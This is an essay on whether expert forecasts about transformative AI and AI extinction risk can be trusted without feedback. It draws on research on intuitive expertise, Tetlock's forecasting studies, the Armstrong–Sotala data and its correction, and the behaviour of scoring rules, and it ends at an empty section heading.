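# Whether judgments about transformative AI can be trusted without practice and feedback

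## How practice and feedback produce good judgment

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined the term roughly this way for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. A later note, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, repeats the organisation's estimate of at least a 10% chance that such AI would arrive by 2036. Other people estimate the existential risk from AI, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Sceptics reply that all these numbers are guesses, because nobody has ever practised making such judgments and seen how they turned out. The strength of this objection depends partly on how practice improves judgment in the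 fields where it works.

A practice loop is a repeated cycle of making a judgment, learning the outcome and correcting the next judgment. A nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit who looks at an infant and suspects an infection has this kind of loop, because the nurse learns within days whether the suspicion was right and soon has another infant to assess. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 5%, or at 50%, has no comparable loop. There is only one such century, the forecaster may not live to the end of it, and no single outcome could show either number to be wrong.

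### Intuition as recognition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter on nurses who could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a set of cues, some of them new to the medical literature and a few of them the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers in a follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at a different hospital and built a training programme on them.

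Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in people and computers, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. The nurse sees that an infant is ill much as anyone sees that a friend is tired, and would find it about as hard to list the signs.

Chess provides the best evidence for this account. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master remembers 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. They also showed masters and weaker players a board for a few moments and asked them to reconstruct it. Larrick and Feiler (2015) report in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the masters did better only when the position could have come from a real game. They had no advantage on random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they had stored chess patterns and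 were not simply born with better memories.

### The two conditions

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had spent his studying fire commanders and other professionals whose intuitions were good. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They reasoned that if skilled intuition is recognition, people can develop it only under two conditions.

One condition for learning good judgment is a valid environment, where the cues a judge can observe are reliably connected to the outcomes being judged. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably shows signs of it beforehand, whether or not anyone can name them. Public information is a poor guide to a share's future price, because if it predicted the price, traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. An environment can be valid even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker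 players lose plenty of good bets, but good bets win more often over time, and players can learn to spot them.

Good judgment also requires an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which takes prolonged practice with quick, clear feedback. The number of hours spent practicing is a poor measure of that opportunity on its own. *Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a study of 44,213 players on Chess.com, found that players spent more than 90% of their time playing games, although activities closer to deliberate practice were 3.61 times as efficient for learning.

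Skilled intuition requires both a regular environment and a chance to learn its regularities, and either condition can fail while the other holds. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has suffered unexpected damage. The physics is as regular as in any other fire, but the crew has had no chance to learn how this sort of building behaves. A stock trader makes thousands of bets and sees a clear result for each, but has hardly any valid cues to learn from. Even when both conditions seem to hold, people sometimes fail to develop skill. Baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would do well, but many kept giving too much weight to a player's looks.

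Forecasters clearly have no opportunity to learn how to predict an AI catastrophe, but it is harder to tell whether the environment is valid. It may resemble the skyscraper, with real regularities that nobody has yet had the chance to learn, or the stock market. The usual way to find out is to watch whether anyone gets good at the task, which can take a long time even when outcomes do arrive. Kahneman and Klein judged the validity of long-range political forecasting to be close to zero only after Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, which ran for many years.

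Predictions can be better than chance even in low-validity environments. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgments with those of mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63, the humans did better in 8, and the remaining 65 showed no difference. Their explanation is that statistical analysis can find weak cues that people miss, and a formula applies them the same way every time. But building a formula requires a measurable outcome and a body of similar cases. Lenders have both for loan defaults, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes and near-catastrophes to fit a formula to.

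### Which professions get good

Some psychological studies found experts superb, while others found them hardly better than beginners. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, traced much of this conflict to which experts researchers chose to study. Decision-making researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, where the task is to predict behaviour, while cognitive psychologists had mostly studied fields such as physics.

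Shanteau's review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

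Shanteau's successful and unsuccessful professions differ in their tasks. Experts in the successful professions tend to judge things that don't change while they are being judged. The problems repeat, outcomes are fairly predictable, feedback is available, and experts agree about what they are looking at. They can often split a problem into parts and use objective analysis and decision aids. The unsuccessful professions mostly judge behaviour, in changing and one-off situations, with little feedback. Estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe resembles their tasks in nearly every respect, since it involves the conduct of companies and governments as well as machines, and the technology changes while people study it, though it is debatable whether the problem splits usefully into parts. Shanteau's features tend to occur together, so the lists cannot show how much each unfavourable feature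 would harm judgment on its own. People may be able to judge a one-off task better than the lists suggest if its other features are favourable.

### Feedback that teaches the wrong lesson

Some people get plenty of feedback that makes their judgment worse. Robin Hogarth, a psychologist of judgment, called environments where this happens "wicked". The standard example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that particular patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues, without washing between patients. The patients then fell ill because the physician was spreading the disease, but each new case seemed to confirm the physician's predictions.

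Larrick and Feiler use the word more broadly, for feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. In one of their examples, managers see how the people they hired turn out but never see how the rejected candidates would have done. In another, shopkeepers who sell out of a product learn that demand exceeded their stock, but not by how much. Experiments show that people in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they have had training and have a financial stake in the answer.

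Judgments about AI risk could easily have the same problem. If a warning leads a company to take precautions and nothing bad happens, the precautions may have worked or the warning may have been a false alarm. Critics can count the outcome against the person who gave the warning, and that person can count it as a success, but the outcome doesn't show who is right. Reassurance is also hard to check, because a danger that people choose not to look for may go unnoticed for some time.

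People don't have to learn everything first-hand. Medical students start from the results of thousands of earlier studies, and no one needs to test mushrooms to know that some are poisonous. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning, and it makes up for many gaps in individual experience. It can't directly make up for our lack of experience with transformative AI, because no earlier generation lived through its arrival and recorded what happened. Any help from collective learning has to come from what people have learned about other things.

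### Expertise comes in pieces

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated" expertise and think it is the norm among professionals. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging how a firm will do commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

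Experts and the people observing them both have trouble seeing where the expertise ends. A professional who gets good feedback on short-range tasks becomes justifiably confident about them, then carries that confidence over to long-range judgments about the same subject, where feedback is late and sparse. Kahneman thought this explained a good deal of expert overconfidence. An engineer who trains AI systems may have excellent judgment about whether a training run will work, but that doesn't show that the engineer can judge what AI will do to the world over thirty years. An economist with a good feel for next year's growth is in the same position. This applies to both alarming and reassuring long-range judgments.

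The experts Klein studied were less likely to judge matters outside their competence. Engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists usually refuse to, perhaps because they face direct consequences for their mistakes.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. Each time, he felt strongly that he knew the candidate. He then learned from the training school's statistics that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he remained just as confident about each new case. He called this the illusion of validity.

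An intuitive answer feels the same whether it comes from long experience or a crude shortcut. When most people hear that a student named Julie read fluently at age four, they immediately imagine university grades about as impressive as her early reading. They have judged how impressive her reading was, which is easier, and used that answer to predict her grades. People's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, regardless of its quality, so weak but repetitive evidence can produce strong belief. Both a detailed story in which AI escapes control and a smooth story in which every past technology scare came to nothing can have this effect.

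Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are much better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely match how often events happen. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. But a large study of tournament chess players suggests that good feedback does not always cure overconfidence. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, Heck, Benjamin, Simons and colleagues (2025) questioned 3,388 players who had competed for 18.8 years on average. Each had a public Elo rating, calculated from their results against other rated players. On average, they believed their true strength was 89 points above that rating. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the level they claimed.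 The top-rated players were calibrated, and the weakest overrated themselves most.

This finding concerns chess players' opinions of their own skill, not whether they learn chess. It suggests that a judge's own sense of competence is weak evidence even after years of practice with good feedback, and it must be weaker still without that practice and feedback. Kahneman and Klein advise people to set aside the feeling of certainty and look at the validity of the environment and the judge's history of learning it.

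### Skill, proof of skill and good reasons

Arguments about AI forecasts often run together having a skill, being able to show it, and having good reasons for a belief.

Larrick and Feiler define expertise by superior performance that the expert can reproduce, rather than by credentials or reputation. They look at performance because an astrologer can reason fluently and consistently for years even though the reasoning has no connection to what happens. Requiring reproducible results also screens out luck, since in any large group of stock pickers a few will do well for a while by chance.

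A person can have such a skill without being able to prove it. The nurses were detecting infections before any researcher asked them about it. Proving a skill to outsiders requires a track record, which is a set of past predictions compared with recorded outcomes. So the absence of a track record does not by itself establish the absence of skill. But Kahneman and Klein argue that without an opportunity to learn, an intuition can be correct only by luck.

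Warrant is what makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the believer has a record of success. In a puzzle that Kahneman and Klein discuss, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once that the ball costs 10 cents. Someone with no history of solving puzzles can work out that this would make the total $1.20, and that 5 cents is right. That working is the warrant for the answer, and anyone can check it. The nurses, by contrast, could at first give no reasons for their judgments, so other people's reason to trust them was how often they were right.

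Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuitive judgments, which come to mind without deliberate reasoning. They treated deliberate calculation as a separate process and did not claim that it needs the two conditions they set for trusting intuition. Their analysis therefore applies to a hunch about AI catastrophe, but whether it applies to a chain of explicit reasoning on the subject depends on how much of the chain rests on hunches.

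### Which AI questions get answers

Some questions about AI allow, or could allow, practice with feedback. Benchmarks are standard tests of what AI systems can do, and a forecast of next year's score on one can be checked next year, which gives the forecaster usable feedback. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that subject experts and superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in forecasting tournaments, had both underestimated progress on three of these tests.

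In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at AI conferences about both near and distant milestones. To gauge respondents' forecasting ability, they asked about milestones that might come within three years, such as self-driving cars of a certain level and an AI victory over professionals at the video game Dota 2. They also asked when AI would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The median answer was a 50% chance within 50 years, and many of the respondents will have retired before they can check that forecast.

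The answers to economic questions arrive late and are unclear. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the median economist, AI company employee, policy researcher, skilled forecaster and member of the public each expected annual US growth of 2.5%, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. The growth figures will be published, but an extra half a percentage point could have several causes, and economists will argue about how much of it came from AI. People could even disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defined it as AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work, which differs from Karnofsky's test, and they noted that specialists had not agreed on a threshold.

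Extinction is the extreme case, because a forecaster who gave it a high probability and was right would not be alive to learn from it.

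## The argument that unpractised judgments about AI are guesses

Philosophers have faced a similar objection to their own judgments. They often test a theory against intuitions about an imagined case. Suppose someone looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, and so reads the right time by luck. Most philosophers judge at once that this person doesn't know the time, and they count that judgment against any theory of knowledge that implies otherwise. Experimental philosophers found that undergraduates' intuitions could shift with details that should make no difference. Some philosophers replied that only trained professionals' intuitions count as evidence.

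Clarke (2013), in *Intuitions as Evidence, Philosophical Expertise and the Developmental Challenge*, rejected this reply. Recent studies had found that professional philosophers' intuitions vary a good deal too, and research on other professions gave Clarke a reason to doubt that philosophical training makes intuitions accurate at all. The argument from other professions runs:

1. Researchers have examined a significant number of fields where professionals acquired accurate intuitions, and in all of them the professionals had clear, reliable and timely feedback.
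2. Philosophers have no such feedback on their intuitions.
3. So it is very unlikely that professional philosophers have developed accurate intuitions.

A nurse who senses that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon learns whether the patient had one, but philosophers who judge that the person with the stopped clock lacks knowledge can't check their judgment against what knowledge really is. Clarke therefore thought that anyone who credits philosophers with trained intuitions must explain how the training works. Weinberg and three colleagues made an earlier version of the argument in 2010, but they concluded only that nobody has evidence that philosophical training improves intuitions.

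### The same argument about AI

The same argument can be made about AI. Wherever researchers have found accurate professional judgment, the professionals could learn from clear, reliable and timely feedback. Nobody has had such feedback on when transformative AI will arrive or whether it will cause a catastrophe. So it is very unlikely that anybody judges these things accurately, whether they think the risk is high or low.

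This argument is stronger than Clarke's in one respect. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, rejects Clarke's conclusion because philosophers mostly do something other than predict, but does not dispute that people need feedback to become good at predicting. Bach's objection does not apply to people who give a date for transformative AI, because they are making a prediction.

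As Bach points out, the argument is inductive. Clarke generalises from fields that researchers have examined to one they have not, so the premises could be true and the conclusion false. How strongly the premises support the conclusion depends on how well the examined fields represent the new one, and there are several reasons to doubt that they represent it well.

To establish that professionals are accurate, researchers need to compare their judgments with outcomes. If the outcomes take fifty years to arrive, the people making the judgments can hardly appear on a list of proven experts, however good they are. Part of the link between accuracy and feedback may therefore come from what researchers can measure. Almost nobody has measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, Open Philanthropy looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or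 more years ahead and found little to learn from. Past forecasts were often too vague to score, rarely included probabilities, and sometimes concerned things that nobody could later look up.

The professions Shanteau found successful also had advantages besides feedback, which may explain part of their success. A clear case of accurate long-range judgment without long-range feedback would count directly against the generalisation. One exception would not much weaken a pattern found across many professions, but it would matter more if the task resembled forecasting AI.

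AI forecasters do get feedback on smaller questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, so the claim that they lack it is also open to question. How much this feedback helps depends on whether skill at those questions carries over to forecasting transformative AI.

### Armstrong and Sotala's data

Armstrong and Sotala presented much of this argument in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), a year before Clarke's article appeared. They used Shanteau's list of features that help or hinder experts to assess the task of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They found that the only feature clearly in the task's favour was that people expect and tolerate some errors. The worst problem was the lack of feedback. Most AI experts would never learn how their predictions turned out, so they had to rely on untested impressions of a machine that had never existed.

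Armstrong and Sotala then checked whether actual predictions looked as poor as the theory implied. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI from the literature, going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, and the year by which the predictor thought the chance would reach 50% if they gave probabilities.

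The predicted dates were scattered, and experts often differed by fifty years. The dates also clustered 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, a range that included 21 of the 62 predictions the paper attributed to experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 it attributed to non-experts (39%). Armstrong and Sotala took the similarity as a strong hint that both groups were reasoning in the same way, though they allowed that the experts might still prove more accurate. They found the same clustering in 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without AI arriving.

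They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive around the time they expect to die, when it could still save them. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

### The spreadsheet error

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. It had a column for how each predictor arrived at a date, and one possible entry was "expert authority". That label seems to have covered both experts who gave no reason beyond their own intuition and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. It was applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, which matches the sizes of the two groups in the 2012 paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the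 column.

So experts who explained their reasoning were counted as non-experts. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons on one occasion but not on another. Such repeat entries made up only a little over 10% of the data, and Grace estimated that about ten of the 95 entries were obviously in the wrong group. But the paper had compared styles of justification, so its result is weak evidence about whether expertise helps.

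Armstrong redid the analysis with the predictors sorted by occupation, and the groups no longer looked alike. People working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions. The figure was 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. Half of the predictions in that last group were for more than 75 years away, compared with 8% in the AGI group. These percentages come from very few predictions, and they show only that the groups held different opinions. People who expect AGI soon are presumably more likely to choose to work on it, so the AGI researchers' earlier dates need not reflect better knowledge.

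The original result is still cited. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) repeat that expert predictions were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", without mentioning the correction Grace had published ten years earlier.

Several of Armstrong and Sotala's points do not depend on the faulty column. Their use of Shanteau's list still holds, since it concerns the task and doesn't use the data. Their point about the scatter of predictions also holds. Predictions that differ by fifty years cannot all be close to the truth, so many of these predictors must have been badly wrong, whenever AI arrives. That is fair evidence against trusting an AI expert picked at random, but it doesn't rule out that a few of them were good.

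The bunching of predicted dates is weaker evidence. It looks suspicious when people in 1970 and people in 2010 both say "about twenty years", because they cannot both be right. In Armstrong's corrected figures, every group except "everyone else" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead. But these predictions' resemblance to failed ones means less than it seems to, because a prediction can fail only once its date has passed, so the failed group leaves out most long-range predictions.

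More recent forecasts haven't kept the same distance either. Sarma and colleagues report that the typical forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. That shortened the expected wait from roughly fifty years to seven. These forecasters were evidently not just saying "twenty years" out of habit, though Metaculus's criteria for AGI are fairly easy to meet, and nobody yet knows whether the newer date is any more accurate.

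### Experts who had time to think

The generalisation about feedback has a gap, since Clarke's premise, like the work of Kahneman and Klein, is about intuitions. Some people who forecast AI rely on intuition, and Armstrong and Sotala found predictors who said so openly. Others build models or write out long arguments, and a sceptic who wants to dismiss their conclusions too needs evidence that careful thought also fails without good feedback.

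The best-known evidence comes from Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. Tetlock might ask an expert whether a governing party would lose ground, hold steady or gain at the next election, or whether a country's growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The expert divided ten points among the three outcomes according to how likely each seemed.

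Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions this way and waited to see what happened. He scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is how far they gave high probabilities to things that happened and low ones to things that didn't.

The experts barely beat a rule that gave each outcome an equal chance. They did worse than simple formulas that projected the recent past forward, and much worse than more elaborate statistical models. Specialists were no more accurate on their own subjects than experts from other fields, though they were more confident.

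The experts did slightly better than chance and far better than a comparison group of Berkeley undergraduates, but popular accounts often exaggerate how badly they did. The Journal of Accountancy, for example, said they had done no better than monkeys throwing darts. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questionnaire favoured the equal-odds rule. Tetlock had already left out absurd answers, such as growth of a million per cent, so the rule could not lose accuracy by giving them equal odds. Recognising absurd answers may be a large part of what experts know, but people still disagree about which AI outcomes are absurd.

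Most of the study's questions came due within one, three or five years. Tetlock later wrote that it offered no direct evidence about forecasts beyond five years, although Kahneman and Klein had cited it as showing that experts fail at long-term forecasting. If anything, the short horizons make the study more troubling for AI forecasters, who usually look further ahead.

These experts had plenty of knowledge and were free to think before they answered, so the study suggests that deliberate reasoning does not make up for a difficult environment. One exercise in the book suggests that extra deliberation can even make forecasts worse. Tetlock asked some experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as many detailed scenarios involving elections, referendums and economic downturns. Their probabilities on the simple question added up to 1, as they should, but on the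 detailed version they added up to 1.58 on average. Among "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas instead of one big one, the total was 2.09. Until then, foxes had forecast better than "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. When the foxes adjusted their scenario probabilities to add up to 1, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level.

The experts were free to think carefully, but they were filling in a long survey, and many of their answers were probably quick ones. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the experts had little reason to try harder, since they were anonymous and nobody publicly won or lost. In a later tournament that did reward accuracy, training people to avoid common biases improved their forecasts by about 10%, and so did letting them work in teams or trade in prediction markets. This shows that method makes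 a difference, but it can't show that method makes up for missing feedback, because the tournament's questions had answers people could learn from.

Tetlock's 2005 results therefore give the sceptic moderate support. They are good evidence against trusting an expert's opinion about complicated political events just because the expert knows a lot and has thought about it. They are weaker evidence against trusting an argument that someone has written out in full and others have tried to refute, because hardly any of the forecasts in the study came from such an argument.

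### Unpredictable or merely unpractised

Experts might fail at a task because the outcome is unpredictable, or because it is predictable but they have had no chance to learn to predict it. *Why prediction is pointless* (Collins, 2016) describes Tetlock's related distinction between two kinds of sceptic. Ontological sceptics think the world makes prediction impossible, while psychological sceptics blame the way people think.

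Kahneman and Klein thought Tetlock's experts had failed so consistently because large historical developments are too complex to forecast, and they called the task "simply impossible". To illustrate this, they asked what would have happened if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

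If the future of AI follows no regularities, practice would not help. Forecasters could see transformative AI arrive a hundred times and be no better at predicting the date of the next arrival. Arguments and models would also help little, except by showing how wide the range of possible dates is. But if there are regularities that nobody has had the chance to learn from experience, people might learn about them some other way. For example, an engineer who has never seen a particular skyscraper burn may still know from tests on steel how long its frame will stand.

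*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people can predict some distant political events but not others. The study scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear weapons beat other forecasters at predicting which countries would become declared nuclear powers, but specialists in border disputes and secession had no such advantage at predicting changes to borders.

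Nuclear specialists did substantially better than the others on the nuclear forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues scored each probability forecast by squaring the gap between it and what happened, so zero is perfect and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear within the period, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be chance.

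None of the nuclear specialists could have practised 25-year forecasts. In 1988 the atomic bomb was only 43 years old, and hardly anyone has a career long enough to make more than one such forecast and see its outcome. So this looks like accurate long-range judgment without long-range feedback, which would weaken the sceptic's generalisation. The specialists had presumably learned from shorter-range events, such as watching particular weapons programmes advance or stall.

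The result has to be treated with care because only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists, and only three countries on the list changed status. Tetlock and colleagues say they deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was placid. Transformative AI is a much less favourable subject because it has no past cases and the technology is changing quickly.

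People may be able to judge the risk of an event that nobody can predict. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but can say how the risk depends on the steepness of the slope, the type of soil and the severity of storms. Someone who thinks the date of transformative AI is unpredictable could still have good reasons to think that faster chip production brings it closer, or that weak security makes a catastrophe more likely. Turning such reasons into a percentage is harder here than it is for engineers, who have seen many houses slide.

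Armstrong and Sotala thought how well people can predict AI would depend on what building it requires. Forecasters can do fairly well if it takes mostly money and hard work, as project managers often do when they estimate how long other people's projects will take. They probably can't if it takes new ideas. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will settle a famous open question such as whether P equals NP, even though they know what the question is, and an AI researcher may not know which ideas are missing. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many people who predicted AI from the growth of computing power never showed that computing power would be enough.

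Sarma and colleagues make a similar division in AI forecasting, where they consider trends in computing power a highly robust signal and specific dates for AGI a poor one. So some parts of AI's future are probably regular and others chaotic, and a sceptic who appeals only to the lack of feedback has not shown which are which.

### What the lack of feedback can establish

People who call AI forecasts guesses may mean that the forecaster has no skill, that nobody can show the forecaster has any, or that it is unreasonable to believe the forecast. The lack of feedback supports some of these claims much more strongly than others.

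The argument best supports the claim that nobody can show they are skilled at judging transformative AI, because showing it would take a track record and nobody has one. This holds whatever is true of other professions. Weinberg and colleagues concluded something similar about philosophers. If two AI researchers disagree about the chance of catastrophe, neither can point to a record on that question, and outsiders have no results to help them pick the better judge. One of the two may still be the better judge, since people can have a skill before anyone tests it, as the neonatal nurses did.

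The claim that AI forecasters have no skill is closer to Clarke's own conclusion, and it depends on generalising from other professions. That generalisation counts heavily against gut feelings. If a researcher says "2045" because it feels about right, nothing known about expertise is a reason to trust that feeling, or a feeling that the whole subject is overblown. The case is weaker against forecasters who reason explicitly from what they do know. Tetlock's 2005 results are discouraging for them, but the evidence from nuclear specialists is somewhat encouraging. "Probably not very skilled" is a fair summary for most of them, but it is a weaker claim than "very unlikely to be accurate".

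The argument does not show that beliefs about AI are unreasonable. The sceptic needs an extra premise to show that, for example that a belief about the future is reasonable only if the believer, or someone the believer relies on, has become good at such predictions through practice. That premise is false as a general rule. A person who has never watched a lottery can read that the organisers will draw one of a million tickets and reasonably conclude that any given ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, even though nobody has any skill at predicting lottery winners.

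How reasonable a belief is also depends on how specific and certain it is. Armstrong and Sotala concluded from their evidence that people should be much less certain about when AI will arrive, not that they should have no view or assume it is far off. A forecaster with no special skill could reasonably say that human-level AI might come in five years or in fifty, but not that it will come in 2041.

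Sceptics have a good answer to the lottery example. The lottery's rules are public and complete, so working out the odds takes only arithmetic. Nobody has such rules for AI, so someone who argues that advanced AI is or isn't likely to escape human control has to judge at several points whether a step is plausible and whether something important is missing. If those judgments are as unpractised as a bare guess at the conclusion, writing them out in order may not make the conclusion much more trustworthy.

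## Why a track record cannot show who is right about extinction

A government deciding whether to restrict AI development may hear one forecaster put the chance of extinction at 10% and another put it at one in a million. It needs a reason to believe one over the other, and Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that it has none. Their argument is more about proving forecasting skill than acquiring it.

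### Three supports for a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right: past frequencies, a reliable theory, and the forecaster's own judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have had accidents. Those drivers form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to guide a new estimate. Choosing the class always takes some judgment, and it gets harder as events become more unusual. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides any evidence about whether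 people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A theory can provide a probability without past cases. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds. He has worked out that the suspect is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and he calculates the odds from that. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that physics can similarly provide a probability for asteroid impacts, but they know of no comparable theory of technological progress and governance.

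The remaining option is to rely on judgment, where forecasters can ask for trust based on their track record instead of explaining their numbers. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed by a factor of at least 100.

This list largely excludes arguments that make extinction more or less plausible without producing an exact figure. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reply that such arguments can't justify the exact figures people quote in policy debates, and they seem to be right about those figures.

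### Three obstacles to measuring skill

Metaculus, the forecasting site, tells users in its *FAQ* that scores become a better measure of a forecaster's ability as they accumulate over many forecasts on different topics. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such a track record works for elections and similar events, but they see three obstacles to using it for extinction.

One reason a track record cannot show who is right is that evaluators, like forecasters, need a reference class of similar cases. If someone with an excellent record of calling elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, hardly anyone would take it seriously, because calling elections is too unlike predicting aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is also too unlike anything forecasters have been scored on.

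Long-range forecasts also take a long time to check, which affects forecasters' incentives as well as the measurement of their accuracy. In *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, Michael Dickens (2025) passes on a report that some Metaculus users have joked about giving extinction a low probability because they won't be scored if everyone is dead.

The remaining obstacle is that a track record reveals little about how well someone forecasts rare events. Suppose forecaster A gives AI extinction a 1% chance, forecaster B gives it one in a million, and A has the better record. A may simply be slightly better at everyday questions while overestimating rare disasters by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no scoring rule penalises such overestimation enough for anyone to notice it.

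### How two scoring rules treat unlikely events

A scoring rule is a formula for grading a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues used for their nuclear forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better under both rules.

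| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | almost 0 | 13.82 | 0.000001 |

When a rare event doesn't happen, as is usual, a forecaster who said 1% and one who said one in a million both get nearly perfect Brier and logarithmic scores. If it does happen, the logarithmic score separates them widely, but the Brier score still barely separates them.

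The Brier and logarithmic scores are both "proper", so forecasters get the best average score by stating what they believe. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) showed that the expected Brier penalty for a wrong probability is the square of the error, whichever direction it goes in. The logarithmic score penalises an error towards 50% less than an equal error away from it. If the true chance is 2%, forecasts of 1% and 3% do equally well on average under the Brier score, but 3% does better under the logarithmic score.

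Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. A forecaster who is unsure of a small risk does best by reporting the average of the range, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in a footnote. They overstate this when they conclude that such forecasters have an incentive to report the high end. Someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. This is close to the top of the range, but it isn't an exaggeration, because such a person should expect the event about one time in 200.

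### Forecasters F and G

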